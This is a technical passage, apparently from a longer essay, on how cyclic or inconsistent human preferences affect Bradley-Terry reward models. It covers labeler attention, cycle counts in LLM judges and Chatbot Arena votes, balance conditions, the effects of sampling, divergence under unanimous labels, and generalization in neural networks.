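Here v is the value the labeler would assign after careful thought. Attention measures how strongly a difference in v affects the choice, and the default covers influences such as the order or formatting of the responses. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the log odds are the differences in v multiplied by a constant, so a Bradley-Terry score still fits.

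If attention varies, a score usually won't fit. In Xing's example from the previous section, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Perhaps C is obviously rambling, while A's advantage is a fact that labelers would have to look up. The attention values below produce the log odds in that example.

| | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
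| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 |
| C over A | −2 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Sum | 0 | | 2.0 | |

The true differences add up to zero around the loop, but uneven attention turns them into log odds that add up to 2, so no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits them exactly.

Uneven attention can create a majority cycle when combined with a small bias, but not alone, because multiplying a difference by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Suppose C has attractive formatting that adds 0.5 to its log odds against either of the others. Then B beats C by 1.5 instead of 2, and C beats A by 0.1. The probabilities are 0.60 for A over B, 0.82 for B over C and 0.52 for C over A, which is a majority cycle. If attention had been even, C's score could have accounted for the formatting bias, although the reward model would then have rewarded formatting.

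We can't tell from choice frequencies which of these things has happened, even if we collect more labels of the same kind. Xing proves that any set of true values is compatible with any set of choice probabilities, given suitable defaults. An even split between two responses might mean that they are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that labelers missed.

Xing's direct evidence on attention comes from a visual task. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true differences were known, and some people's choices were six times as sensitive to them as others'. When different people label different pairs, sensitivity can therefore also vary between pairs. Response times also carried information that the choices lacked. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the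 bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. These results make the mechanism plausible, but judging the angle of a bar is much simpler than judging a page of text, and the data don't show how much attention varies among people who label responses.

### What a count of cycles can show

Counting circular answers does not reliably measure how common cyclic preferences are, because coin tosses alone make a quarter of triples circular, as the first section noted. The table below shows how often one independent label per pair gives a circular result under different preferences. The last column gives the ratio of circular results running from A to B to C and back to A to those running the other way.

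| Underlying preferences | Circular results | Ratio of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent among A, B and C | 25% | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry order: 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C, 0.69 for A over C | 22% | 1 |
| Bradley-Terry order: 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C, 0.94 for A over C | 8% | 1 |
| Cycle with three preferences of 0.60 | 28% | 3.4 |
| Cycle with three preferences of 0.80 | 52% | 64 |

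Counting cycles barely distinguishes indifference from a real cycle in which each preference holds 60 percent of the time. The ratio of cycles in one direction to cycles in the other distinguishes them much better. This ratio equals e raised to the power of the cycle sum (the sum of the log-odds around the cycle), so it is exactly 1 whenever Bradley-Terry fits. Researchers need many independent labels on the same three responses to estimate it.

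Counts of circular triples are also misleading when there are many options. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 options, numbered 0 to 101, where someone prefers the higher number in every pair but one. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one circular triple, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, even though reversing that one preference would restore a consistent order in either case.

Counting people who contradict themselves has a similar problem, because one slip can be enough to include someone in the count. In an experiment described in *A Bayesian Mallows Approach to Nontransitive Pair Comparison Data* (Crispino, Arjas and colleagues, 2019), 46 listeners each heard 30 pairs of synthesized sounds and chose the sound in each pair that better suggested human movement. Of these listeners, 37 gave at least one set of circular answers. Crispino and colleagues treat these contradictions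 as mistakes around a hidden consistent ranking, and in one version of their model, mistakes are more likely between similar sounds. Because they assume this ranking exists, their analysis does not rule out real cycles.

### AI judges

Measured cycle rates for AI judges need the same care. In *Taming the Judge*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had several language models judge responses from RewardBench 2, a set of test questions for reward models. They left out questions designed to have ties. Each remaining question had one good response and three worse ones, and each judge compared all six pairs. On average, 4.9 percent of questions had at least one cycle among the four responses, and the highest rate for any judge was 6.7 percent.

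These are percentages of questions, not of triples. If the judge never declares a tie, a question with a cycle has one or two circular triples out of four, so 4.9 percent of questions corresponds to between 1.2 and 2.5 percent of triples. A judge that chose at random would produce a cycle on 62.5 percent of questions, because only 24 of the 64 possible sets of answers form a consistent ranking. The judges were far more consistent than chance, at least on questions where one response was clearly better. With more responses per question, the rate would probably be higher because more triples could form a cycle.

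The cycle rate also depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, four prompts gave cycle rates from 2.3 to 6.7 percent. Accuracy rose with the cycle rate, from 76.8 percent for the most consistent prompt to 85.7 percent for the least consistent. Ties could explain some of this, because a judge that declares more ties has fewer chances to form a cycle or to pick the right response. In any case, a low cycle rate does not make a judge good, because a judge that always chose the longer response would never produce a cycle.

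*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares judges across four scenarios that differ in how close the competing models are in quality. GPT-4-Turbo gave non-transitive judgments in all four, generally more so when the models were closer. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was less consistent in every scenario, and the gap in quality made little difference. The researchers suggest that it could not distinguish the responses and relied on biases instead. Two scenarios had the same percentage of non-transitive judgments but different scores on a measure that accounts for the strength of each preference, which is another weakness of simple counts. According to *ELSPR* (2025), earlier researchers tried six prompt templates to reduce the problem, with limited success.

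These results fit the idea that many of the judges' cycles come from near ties, where small biases can decide the outcome. They don't show how often people would have cyclic preferences over the same responses. Both GPT judges are also several generations old.

### Testing for cycles in human votes

Xing tested votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots. Xing dropped ties, which were 31 percent of the votes, and kept only pairs of chatbots with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group, the 32 chatbots and 74 pairs mentioned in the previous section, had 15,001 votes.

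The cyclic part accounted for 4.2 percent of the total squared size of the log odds, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. Random variation produces some cyclic part even when a score fits perfectly, so Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5 percent in the simulations and was below 3.5 percent in 95 percent of them. Under the model, the probability of a share at least as large as the observed one was 0.008. A separate test of the model's fit gave a probability of 0.007.

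The votes probably contain a small amount of structure that a single score per chatbot cannot represent. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, and Xing estimates that only about 0.0013 of those bits remain after correcting for noise. That remainder is about what would be lost by giving equal scores to three chatbots in a cycle, each preferred to the next 52 percent of the time. Xing found no individual triangle of chatbots that stood out from the noise, so the evidence is for a slight excess over noise across the whole set.

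The result depends somewhat on how Xing handled the data. It held when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 or 200, with probabilities of 0.046 and 0.008. Counting each tie as half a win for both chatbots raised the probability to 0.06 for the same pairs, and the excess was no longer significant when Xing also included pairs with few votes. Xing attributes this to ties pulling every preference toward an even split, which dilutes the pattern. That is reasonable, but ties are real answers from people who saw no clear winner, and leaving them out makes preferences look stronger than they are.

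The test does not identify the cause of the cyclic part, which could be uneven attention, disagreement between voters or differences between prompts. For example, if one chatbot were best at code, another at poetry and another at advice, averaging over prompts could create a cycle even if people agreed about every prompt. Averaging could also hide cycles, because cycles among the responses to individual prompts could cancel out. A reward model has to score individual responses to one prompt, and the Arena result provides little evidence of how often cycles occur there.

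Testing that directly would require repeated votes on every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. Suppose each of three responses beats the next 60 percent of the time, in a cycle. By a standard normal approximation, a study would need about 66 votes per pair, or roughly 200 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the cycle at the 5 percent significance level. If each response beat the next only 52 percent of the time, the study would need about 1,600 votes per pair.

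## What a reward model learns when no score fits

A reward model trained on preferences that no set of scores can represent still learns definite scores. It learns the scores at which every option's predicted number of wins equals its number of wins in the training data. This rule determines the ranking and makes it depend on how often people compare each pair. The rule is easiest to see in a model simpler than a neural network, with one freely adjustable score for each option and enough labels to measure every preference accurately.

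### The closest Bradley-Terry model

As noted earlier, training with the Bradley-Terry loss minimizes the average KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. If people prefer A to B with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence for that pair is

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Scores can produce only some tables of preference probabilities. Training finds the one closest to the true table, as measured by average KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Pukdee and colleagues call this a KL projection. If scores can produce the true table, training recovers the probability for every pair that people compare, whatever the weights.

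When no score fits the preferences, the model has to compromise, and the compromise depends partly on how often people compare each pair. Pairs that people never compare have no weight, so training doesn't directly constrain the model's predictions for them. The loss is also much larger for confident mistakes than for timid ones. If 80 percent of people prefer A to B, predicting 0.5 adds 0.19 nats of loss compared with predicting 0.8, while predicting 0.2 adds 0.83 and predicting 0.01 adds 3.19. Training therefore avoids confident errors on common pairs, but it will produce one on a rare pair if that improves the fit elsewhere.

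Training on a cycle eventually settles, rather than endlessly raising A above B, then B above C, then C above A, because the loss is shaped like a bowl. Xing proves that exactly one set of scores minimizes it, apart from an added constant, provided that comparisons connect all the options and every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. A model of this simple kind will reach the same scores from any starting point.

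Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, reach a similar conclusion about chess-style ratings. Elo changes two players' ratings after every game, so the ratings never stop moving. But there is only one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero, with or without cycles, and the ratings tend to stay close to it. It isn't known whether they have a limiting distribution.

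### Predicted wins equal actual wins

The rule about wins follows from what a single record does to the scores. When A beats B, a training step changes A's score by

η × [1 − σ(s(A) − s(B))]

and lowers B's score by the same amount. Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. When A loses, its score falls by η × σ(s(A) − s(B)). If the model gives A a 90 percent chance, a win therefore raises A's score by 0.1η and a loss lowers it by 0.9η. This is the ordinary gradient step for the Bradley-Terry loss, and it is also the Elo update.

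The scores stop drifting when the expected gains and losses cancel for every option. Let P(A, j) be the true probability that people prefer A to option j, and let w(A, j) be the share of all comparisons that are between those two. For A, the condition is

Σ w(A, j) × P(A, j) = Σ w(A, j) × σ(s(A) − s(j))

where both sums run over all of A's opponents. The left side is A's actual wins and the right side is its predicted wins, each as a share of all comparisons. Hamilton and colleagues call this the stability equation. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, credit Fienberg with deriving the same balance between observed and expected wins in 1979.

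The condition implies that, for a fixed sampling distribution, the scores depend only on each option's total wins, not on which opponents it beat. Suppose people compare three pairs equally often, and their preferences for A over B, B over C and C over A all become five percentage points stronger. Each option gains five points against one opponent and loses five against the other, so its total and its score stay the same, even though the cyclic part of the preferences has grown.

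The option with the highest score has a predicted probability of at least one half of beating each opponent, so by the balance condition it must have won at least half of its comparisons. An option that loses to every other option by a majority therefore can't finish first, however uneven the sampling. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet winner can't finish last, but it can finish second even when people compare every pair equally often.

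### Equal sampling produces the Borda order

When people compare every pair equally often, the scores rank the options by their Borda scores, or average win probabilities. To prove this, drop the equal weights from the balance condition and add one half to each side, as if each option also played an even match against itself. The right side for A becomes

G(s(A)) = Σ σ(s(A) − s(j))

where the sum now includes A itself. Every option has the same function G, because everyone now faces the same list of opponents. G always rises as the score rises, so an option with more wins must have a higher score. Options with equal Borda scores must have equal scores.

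This is why, when A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, each 80 percent of the time, sampling the pairs equally gives all three the same score and a prediction of 0.5 for every pair. *Modeling Intransitivity in Pairwise Comparisons with Application to Baseball Data* (2023) makes the same point with three players, one who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors. If they all play each other equally often, Bradley-Terry correctly rates them as equally skilled, but it predicts a 50 percent chance of winning in games whose results are certain.

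In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe standard reward modeling as applying the Borda rule across hidden contexts, a result they credit to Siththaranjan and colleagues. A hidden context is anything that affects people's choices but isn't in the model's input. For example, a physics student and a five-year-old need different explanations of why the sky is blue. If the prompt doesn't identify who is asking, the model learns from both kinds of judgment together. Pitis and colleagues warn that the Borda rule may underserve some groups. Reward modeling matches the Borda rule exactly only when people compare the options equally often, which is rare in real datasets.

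The Borda result also explains why fitted scores can put a Condorcet winner second. Bertrand and colleagues plot where this happens in their three-player games, and the Borda scores give the boundary exactly. Player 1 beats either opponent with probability γ, so that is its Borda score. Player 2 beats player 3 with probability δ, so its Borda score is (1 − γ + δ)/2. The fit therefore puts player 2 first whenever

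δ > 3γ − 1

If γ is 0.6, that means any δ above 0.8. If γ is at least 2/3, it can't happen, because δ would have to exceed 1.

The balance condition also accounts for the reversal in Xing's attention example, where every majority favors the better response. The log odds there are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, for some small number ε. Near even odds, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so log odds can stand in for probabilities in the balance condition. Setting C's score to zero gives one equation for A and one for B:

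2s(A) − s(B) = 2ε

2s(B) − s(A) = 4ε

The solution is s(A) = 8ε/3 and s(B) = 10ε/3, which puts B above A. B also scores higher when the preferences are too strong for the straight-line approximation. With ε = 0.4, the exact scores are about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The model then predicts that 53 percent of people will prefer B to A, although 60 percent prefer A.

More labels in the same proportions won't correct this, because the scores come from the true probabilities, not a noisy sample. Removing C would correct it, because with only A and B in the data, the model would match their preference exactly and rank A first. B overtakes A only because B beats C by more, so the ranking of two responses can depend on which third response developers included. Comparing A and B more often can also correct it. If the other two pairs share the remaining comparisons equally, A moves ahead of B once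 about 42 percent of all comparisons are between A and B.

### Unequal sampling picks a winner

When preferences form a cycle, the share of comparisons each pair receives can decide the whole ranking. Take the same cycle of 80 percent preferences, but suppose 45 percent of comparisons are between A and B, 45 percent between B and C, and only 10 percent between C and A. The scores are now ln 2 (about 0.69) for A, 0 for B and −ln 2 for C.

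| Pair | Share of comparisons | True probability | Predicted probability | Error | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| B over C | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| C over A | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

These scores satisfy the balance condition. As a share of all comparisons, including those between B and C, A's wins make up 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.38. The model predicts the same share, 0.45 × 2/3 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.38. But it also predicts that 80 percent of people will prefer A to C, when only 20 percent do.

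The last column shows why the rare pair gets the worst prediction. A wins more comparisons against B than the model predicts, so for its total wins to match the prediction, it must fall short by the same number against C. The same is true of B and C, so each pair's error times its share of the comparisons is the same all the way around the loop. The error on a pair is therefore inversely proportional to how often people compare it, and a pair that appears 4.5 times less often has an error 4.5 times as large.

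The usual measures of training would not reveal the problem. The average loss is 0.62, compared with 0.69 for equal sampling, so this model appears to fit better. If developers test it on new comparisons in the same proportions as in training, it agrees with 74 percent of the labels, and a perfect model could agree with only 80 percent. If they test all three pairs equally, agreement falls to 60 percent.

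A ranks first only because A and C are the rare pair. If the preferences stayed the same but the rare pair were A and B, the scores would be ln 2 for B, 0 for C and −ln 2 for A, so B would rank first. If the rare pair were B and C, C would rank first. In effect, training breaks the circle at the pair with the fewest comparisons and ranks the options along the chain that remains.

Comparing one pair more often than the others also distorts the ranking. In the table below, the share of comparisons between C and A varies, and the other two pairs split the rest equally. B's score is always zero, and C's is the negative of A's.

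| Share of comparisons between C and A | A's score | Predicted probability of A over B, and of B over C (truth 0.80) | Predicted probability of A over C (truth 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.24 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 33.3% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 1% | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Approaching zero | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

When half the comparisons are between C and A, the ranking is C, B, A. That gets the common pair right but reverses the other two by a small margin. *Modeling Intransitivity* describes the same effect in rock-paper-scissors. If rock and scissors meet most often and the other two pairings are equally common, Bradley-Terry ranks rock first. The paper calls this an "illusory ranking" because the three players are equally good by any sensible measure.

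These errors are smaller when the cycle is weaker. If only 52 percent of people hold each preference in the cycle, and the three pairs make up 45, 45 and 10 percent of the comparisons, the model predicts that about 52 percent of people prefer A to C, when 48 percent do. The winner is still arbitrary, but the predictions are off by only a few percentage points.

### The range of possible scores

Hamilton and colleagues prove that whenever no set of scores can reproduce the true probabilities, at least two sampling distributions lead to different scores. This applies even when the preferences have a clear order.

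Their proof uses datasets with just enough comparisons to connect all the options. Only one path then connects any two options, and their scores differ by the sum of the log odds along it. In the 80 percent cycle, comparing only A with B and B with C puts A above C by 2 ln 4, or 2.77. Comparing only A with B and A with C puts C above A by ln 4, or 1.39. The two values for A's score minus C's differ by 4.16, the cycle sum.

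Because the scores change smoothly with the sampling distribution, the scores in between are possible too. Hamilton and colleagues call the set of scores that different sampling distributions can produce the "Elotope". It is a single point when Bradley-Terry fits exactly, and it grows with the cyclic part of the log odds.

For the 80 percent cycle, we can work out the whole set by running the calculation backward. Choose any three scores for which the predicted probabilities of A over B, B over C and C over A are all below 0.8. Then give each pair a share of the comparisons proportional to

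1 / (0.8 − predicted probability)

Share times error is then the same for every pair, so the balance condition holds and training will produce the chosen scores. For predictions of 2/3, 2/3 and 0.2, the formula gives 7.5, 7.5 and 1.67, which normalize to the 45, 45 and 10 percent split. Scores close to zero meet the requirement in any order, so training can produce all six rankings of the three options. A developer who controlled the sampling could choose the ranking without changing any labels.

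Developers could also do this by accident, particularly if they choose the next comparisons using the current scores. Suppose they make 90 percent of comparisons between neighbors in the current ranking, perhaps because close contests seem more informative. If the ranking starts as A, B, C, they will rarely compare C with A, the pair whose preference contradicts that order, so the fitted scores will keep it. If the ranking starts as B, C, A or C, A, B, the same policy will preserve that order instead. Other ways of choosing comparisons may prevent the scores from settling at all. Hamilton and colleagues cite evidence that Elo ratings may not converge when the choice of opponents depends on current ratings, which they attribute to sampling.

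Errors can also spread to options outside the cycle. Suppose people are evenly divided between a fourth option, D, and each of the other three. If developers compare D only with A, it gets the same score as A. When the comparisons among the other three are split 45, 45 and 10 percent, that score is ln 2, so the model predicts that 80 percent of people will prefer D to C. The correct figure is 50 percent. The comparisons between D and A are accurate and the model matches them perfectly, so D's error comes entirely from A's position in the cycle.

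### Labels that never vary

When labels on a pair are unanimous, unlike in the cases so far, the true log odds are infinite and the scores may not settle. If A beats B in every record and there are no other options, the loss is −ln σ(s(A) − s(B)). Increasing s(A) − s(B) always lowers this loss, so no finite gap minimizes it.

But unanimous labels don't always cause this problem. Ford found the exact condition in 1957. As Butler and Whelan state it, the best-fitting scores are all finite if and only if the options cannot be split into two groups with the first group winning every comparison between them. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates the condition using a graph with an arrow from each winner to each option it has beaten at least once. The scores are finite if you can get from any option to any other by following the arrows.

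Comparisons that connect all the options don't guarantee a maximum likelihood estimate (MLE), the set of best-fitting scores. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that Ford's condition also depends on which options won. Developers can therefore check it only after collecting the labels.

A cycle passes Ford's test even if every label is unanimous, because the arrows run from A to B to C and back to A. If the three pairs are sampled equally, the three scores are equal. If 45 percent of comparisons are A against B, 45 percent are B against C and 10 percent are C against A, the scores are still finite, at about 1.34, 0 and −1.34. The model then gives A a 94 percent chance of beating C, although C wins every comparison between them. If the labels were consistent instead, with every labeler ranking A above B above C, the gaps between scores would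 grow without limit.

This contrast is especially sharp in small datasets. With only one label for each pair of three options, the best-fitting scores are finite only when the three labels form a cycle, and then they are all equal. With ten labels per pair, Ford's condition almost always holds for the 80 percent cycle. It fails about 11 percent of the time for preferences that fit Bradley-Terry (80 percent for A over B, 80 percent for B over C and 94 percent for A over C), because A wins every comparison or C loses every one.

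Adding an option D that always beats A, B and C creates chains of wins from D to the other three, but none back to D. By Butler and Whelan's classification, the fitted probability that one option beats another is strictly between 0 and 1 if chains of wins run in both directions between them, and 1 if they run only from the first to the second. The scores for A, B and C therefore stay a finite distance apart, while the gap between D and the other three grows without limit.

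Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the scores in the direction that lowers the loss, approaches this result very slowly. As D's lead grows, its wins become less surprising and each one raises its score by less. If people compare all six pairs equally often and every score starts at zero, the gap G after training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) satisfies

G + e^G ≈ 1 + 2t/3

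The gap is about 4.2 at t = 100, 6.5 at t = 1,000 and 8.8 at t = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in training adds about ln 10, or 2.3, while A, B and C stay exactly level. The size of D's lead therefore reflects how long training lasted, not how much better people think D is.

Ji and Telgarsky prove a general version of this result in *The implicit bias of gradient descent on nonseparable data* (2019). They study logistic regression, of which Bradley-Terry fitting is a special case, on data that can be divided into a part the model can predict perfectly and a part it cannot. On the first part, the parameters keep growing and their direction approaches the one that separates winners from losers by the widest margin, while on the second they approach a finite optimum. In the four-option example, D's comparisons are the first part and the cycle is the second. An earlier version, *Risk and parameter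 convergence of logistic regression* (2018), includes a lower bound showing that with a constant step size, the parameters grow roughly logarithmically in the number of steps.

The two parts also converge at very different speeds. After t steps, the error in the finite part shrinks at least as fast as (ln t)²/√t, while the error in the direction is guaranteed to shrink only as fast as ln(ln t)/ln t. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018) similarly finds very slow convergence to the widest-margin direction when a model can predict all the data perfectly. A developer could therefore see the scores inside a cycle settle long before the scores outside it do.

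Some score gaps have no correct value. Suppose D and E both always beat A, B and C, but nobody compares D with E. No chain of wins connects D and E in either direction, so the probability that D beats E is arbitrary in Butler and Whelan's terms, meaning that any value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well. Gradient descent still produces a value. If D's comparisons are twice as common as E's, and both sets are spread evenly over a balanced cycle of A, B and C, D's score ends up higher by about ln 2. The model then predicts that two thirds of people will prefer D to E, only because D appeared more often.

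Developers can keep the gaps finite by stopping training early or by adding a regularization penalty for large scores. If they add λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to the loss, D's lead in the four-option example levels off at about 3.0 when λ is 0.01 and about 4.9 when λ is 0.001. Both settings rank D first and leave the cycle tied. But the labels provide no basis for preferring one gap over the other, so the developer in effect chooses the gap by setting λ.

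Butler and Whelan recommend instead identifying the probabilities that must be 0 or 1, setting those comparisons aside, and then fitting finite scores to the rest. This works well for a league with a few dozen teams but is much less useful for typical reward-model data, where each prompt has its own responses and often only one labeled pair. If every response had its own score, almost every gap between scores would grow without limit, leaving almost nothing to fit. A neural network, however, can't adjust each response's score separately, because it uses the same weights to score all of them.

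## How neural networks generalize from cyclic comparisons

A table of scores has a separate entry for every option, so a comparison can affect other options only through chains of comparisons. A neural network computes all its scores from the same weights, so training on one comparison also changes the scores of similar options, including ones that nobody has labeled. Reward models depend on this to score new text, but it also means that a cycle can affect options outside it even when no chain of comparisons connects them.

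### How shared weights spread a conflict

Suppose a reward model scores a response by multiplying a single weight, w, by a single input, which is 1 for a detailed response, 0 for a medium one and −1 for a brief one. On one prompt, 80 percent of people prefer detailed to medium, 80 percent prefer medium to brief, and 80 percent prefer brief to detailed. On a second prompt, people compare only a detailed response with a brief one, and 80 percent again prefer the brief one.

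If developers train the model on only the first prompt, with equal numbers of each comparison, it learns w = 0 and scores all three responses equally. If they train it on only the second prompt, it learns w = −ln 2 and correctly predicts that 80 percent of people prefer brief to detailed. If each prompt supplies half the comparisons, it learns w of about −0.42 and predicts 70 percent. The true figure is 80 percent on both prompts, so the model is wrong even on the second, which has no cycle. The error comes from the medium response, which appears only on the first prompt.

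The second prompt also affects the first, whose three responses no longer tie. The model now ranks them brief, medium, detailed, which reverses two of the three majority preferences. A larger network could avoid both errors if it could distinguish the prompts and had enough labels for each. But for responses without labels, any network has to rely on their similarity to responses it was trained on.

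*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modeling with a chatbot leaderboard that ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons. In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so N responses have only N/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each response from random comparisons takes on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 responses, that is roughly a million comparisons, but the dataset would have only 50,000.

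When each response appears in only one comparison, individual responses can't form a cycle, but kinds of responses still can. A detailed response might beat a medium-length one on one prompt, a medium-length response might beat a brief one on another, and a brief response might beat a detailed one on a third. A table of scores could fit all three results, but the one-weight model would again learn w = 0. This can happen even if nobody's preferences are cyclic on any single prompt.

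### What theory guarantees for deep reward models

Sun and colleagues prove that a deep Bradley-Terry model can learn from such sparse data under certain conditions. The network must receive each prompt and response as an embedding, a list of d numbers that represents the text. There must also be a true reward function of the embedding, smooth enough to learn, whose differences determine the preference probabilities. If training gets close enough to the lowest loss the network can reach, then for large n the error in its predicted probabilities is at most

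constant × L × (log n)² × n^(−k/(k + d))

Here n is the number of comparisons, L is the number of layers, and k is larger for smoother reward functions. The error is a KL divergence with very large log ratios capped.

The bound shrinks quickly only when d is small. With k = 4 and d = 4, the last factor is n^(−1/2), so 100 times as many comparisons make it ten times smaller. With d = 1,000, the same increase makes it only about 2 percent smaller, while (log n)² grows by more than that. Embeddings from language models often have thousands of dimensions, so the theorem supports the method in principle but provides little information about how it performs on datasets of realistic size.

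A corollary extends the result from probabilities to score gaps over most of the embedding space. Its error bound has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p lies between the true and predicted probabilities, so the bound is about 25 times looser when p is near 99 percent than when it is near 50 percent. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers should compare responses whose rewards are fairly close.

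Cycles break the assumption that a true reward function exists. Sun and colleagues propose the easier goal of recovering only the order of the true rewards, and show that an ordinary classifier can do this if labelers pick the response with the higher true reward at least half the time, and more often when the gap is wider. No reward function can satisfy this condition in a majority cycle.

With enough data, a flexible scalar network should still approach the closest Bradley-Terry model described in the previous section, so more comparisons would bring it closer to predictions that are wrong for the cycle.

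### Kirchner's experiment

In the 2022 forum post mentioned in the first section, Kirchner set out to recover a utility function, which gives each outcome a number that reflects how much a person values it. The textbook method is to rank all the outcomes and then have people compare each one with lotteries between the best and the worst. Kirchner considered this impractical and instead trained a small multilayer perceptron, a basic network of fully connected layers, to order a list from pairwise choices using the Bradley-Terry loss.

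When the choices were consistent, the loss was close to zero after 20,000 steps, and the scores rose along the list at roughly equal intervals. The labels showed only which item was better, so the equal spacing probably came from training. Gradient descent approaches the widest-margin solution, which spaces the items equally when the list is fully ordered.

Kirchner then made 10 percent of the choices random, and the network still recovered the order. If a random choice is a coin toss, 95 percent of the labels are correct, so items higher on the list still win more often. This is enough to preserve the order under equal sampling.

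In the last experiment, Kirchner made the choices non-transitive, so that they formed a loop. The network recovered a reasonable approximation of the original order, but the scores near the loop were squeezed together. The table below shows why, using seven items that each have a separate score, with every pair compared equally often. The better item wins 95 percent of the time, except that in the last column one preference is reversed, so item 5 beats item 3 95 percent of the time.

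| Item | Score without a loop | Score when 5 beats 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.64 | 3.38 |
| 2 | 2.21 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1.06 | 0 |
| 6 | −2.21 | −1.96 |
| 7 | −3.64 | −3.38 |

Items 3, 4 and 5 each beat one member of the loop and lose to the other, and they have the same record against the rest of the list. They therefore have the same number of wins and receive equal scores. If the labels had no noise, the score gaps around the loop would keep growing with longer training, while those inside it would stay finite.

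The model can give unequal scores to items in a longer loop. Suppose each of items 3 to 6 beats every later one, except that 6 always beats 3, and there is no noise. Items 3 and 4 get equal scores, as do 5 and 6, with the first pair ln 3 above the second. The model then predicts that 75 percent of people prefer item 3 to item 6, although item 6 is preferred in every labelled comparison of the two.

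Kirchner was hopeful about the squeezing, because outcomes that people can't reliably tell apart may have similar utility, in which case the fitted scores might make the lotteries unnecessary. This is reasonable when people are confused, because their choices are then close to an even split. But a loop can also consist of strong preferences, as in the table, where people choose 3 over 4, 4 over 5 and 5 over 3 with 95 percent consistency.

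If coin tosses replaced those three preferences, each item would have the same expected number of wins as before. The Bradley-Terry loss depends on the labels only through those totals, so any network that scores items separately would have the same expected loss on both datasets, whatever its weights. Equal scores therefore can't show whether people are indifferent or have circular preferences. Someone who is indifferent would accept any of the three items, while someone with circular preferences would want to trade any of them for another. Treating the items as equal may still be a sensible compromise, but that is a decision about how to resolve the conflict, since the scores aren't evidence that the items are equally good.

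Kirchner also asked how inconsistent preferences could be before it became impossible to infer a consistent utility function. A commenter replied that a best-fitting function always exists, and Kirchner suggested checking whether it predicts choices better than a coin toss. This test would detect the 80 percent cycle under equal sampling but miss it under the uneven sampling in the previous section, where the fitted scores predict choices better than a coin toss even though their ranking is arbitrary.

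The experiment was also too simple to show how a conflict spreads through shared weights. When a commenter asked why a table of scores wouldn't be enough, Kirchner agreed that a network was overkill for this example and said its advantage was generalizing to new items. The list didn't test that. Kirchner also didn't settle how the network's architecture affects the scores or how many of the possible comparisons it needs.

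### Extending an order to unseen pairs

Psychologists study a similar kind of generalization with a task called transitive inference. The learner sees only neighboring pairs from a hidden order, such as A over B and B over C, and then has to choose between items farther apart. Humans, monkeys, rats, fish and wasps have all taken versions of this test.

A scalar network that learns the neighboring pairs will also predict the other pairs correctly, because its scores put all the items in one order. A pair-input model reads both items together and predicts the winner without scoring each one, so it could learn A over B and B over C and still predict C over A.

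Some pair-input models extend the order anyway. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, studied models with fixed internal features and a trained output layer. Many solutions fit the neighboring pairs, but training tends to find the one with the smallest weights, which is mostly a ranking that the model can apply to new pairs. Networks that also learned their internal features did worse. Lippl and colleagues found that these networks kept their weights small by encoding the trained pairs locally, without a transitive order.

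But learning features doesn't always prevent generalization. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* reports that some trained networks generalized perfectly despite having no obvious transitive structure beforehand, including on a version of the task that required working memory.

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, generalize differently depending on whether they store the order in their weights or read it from their input. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers on neighboring pairs from lists of seven images. When the order stayed fixed throughout training, the models stored it in their weights and extended it to distant pairs. In another experiment, the order changed with every example, so the models had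 to read it from labeled pairs in their input. These models did well on neighboring pairs but failed on distant pairs from the middle of the list. They had learned to find the matching pair in the input and copy its label.

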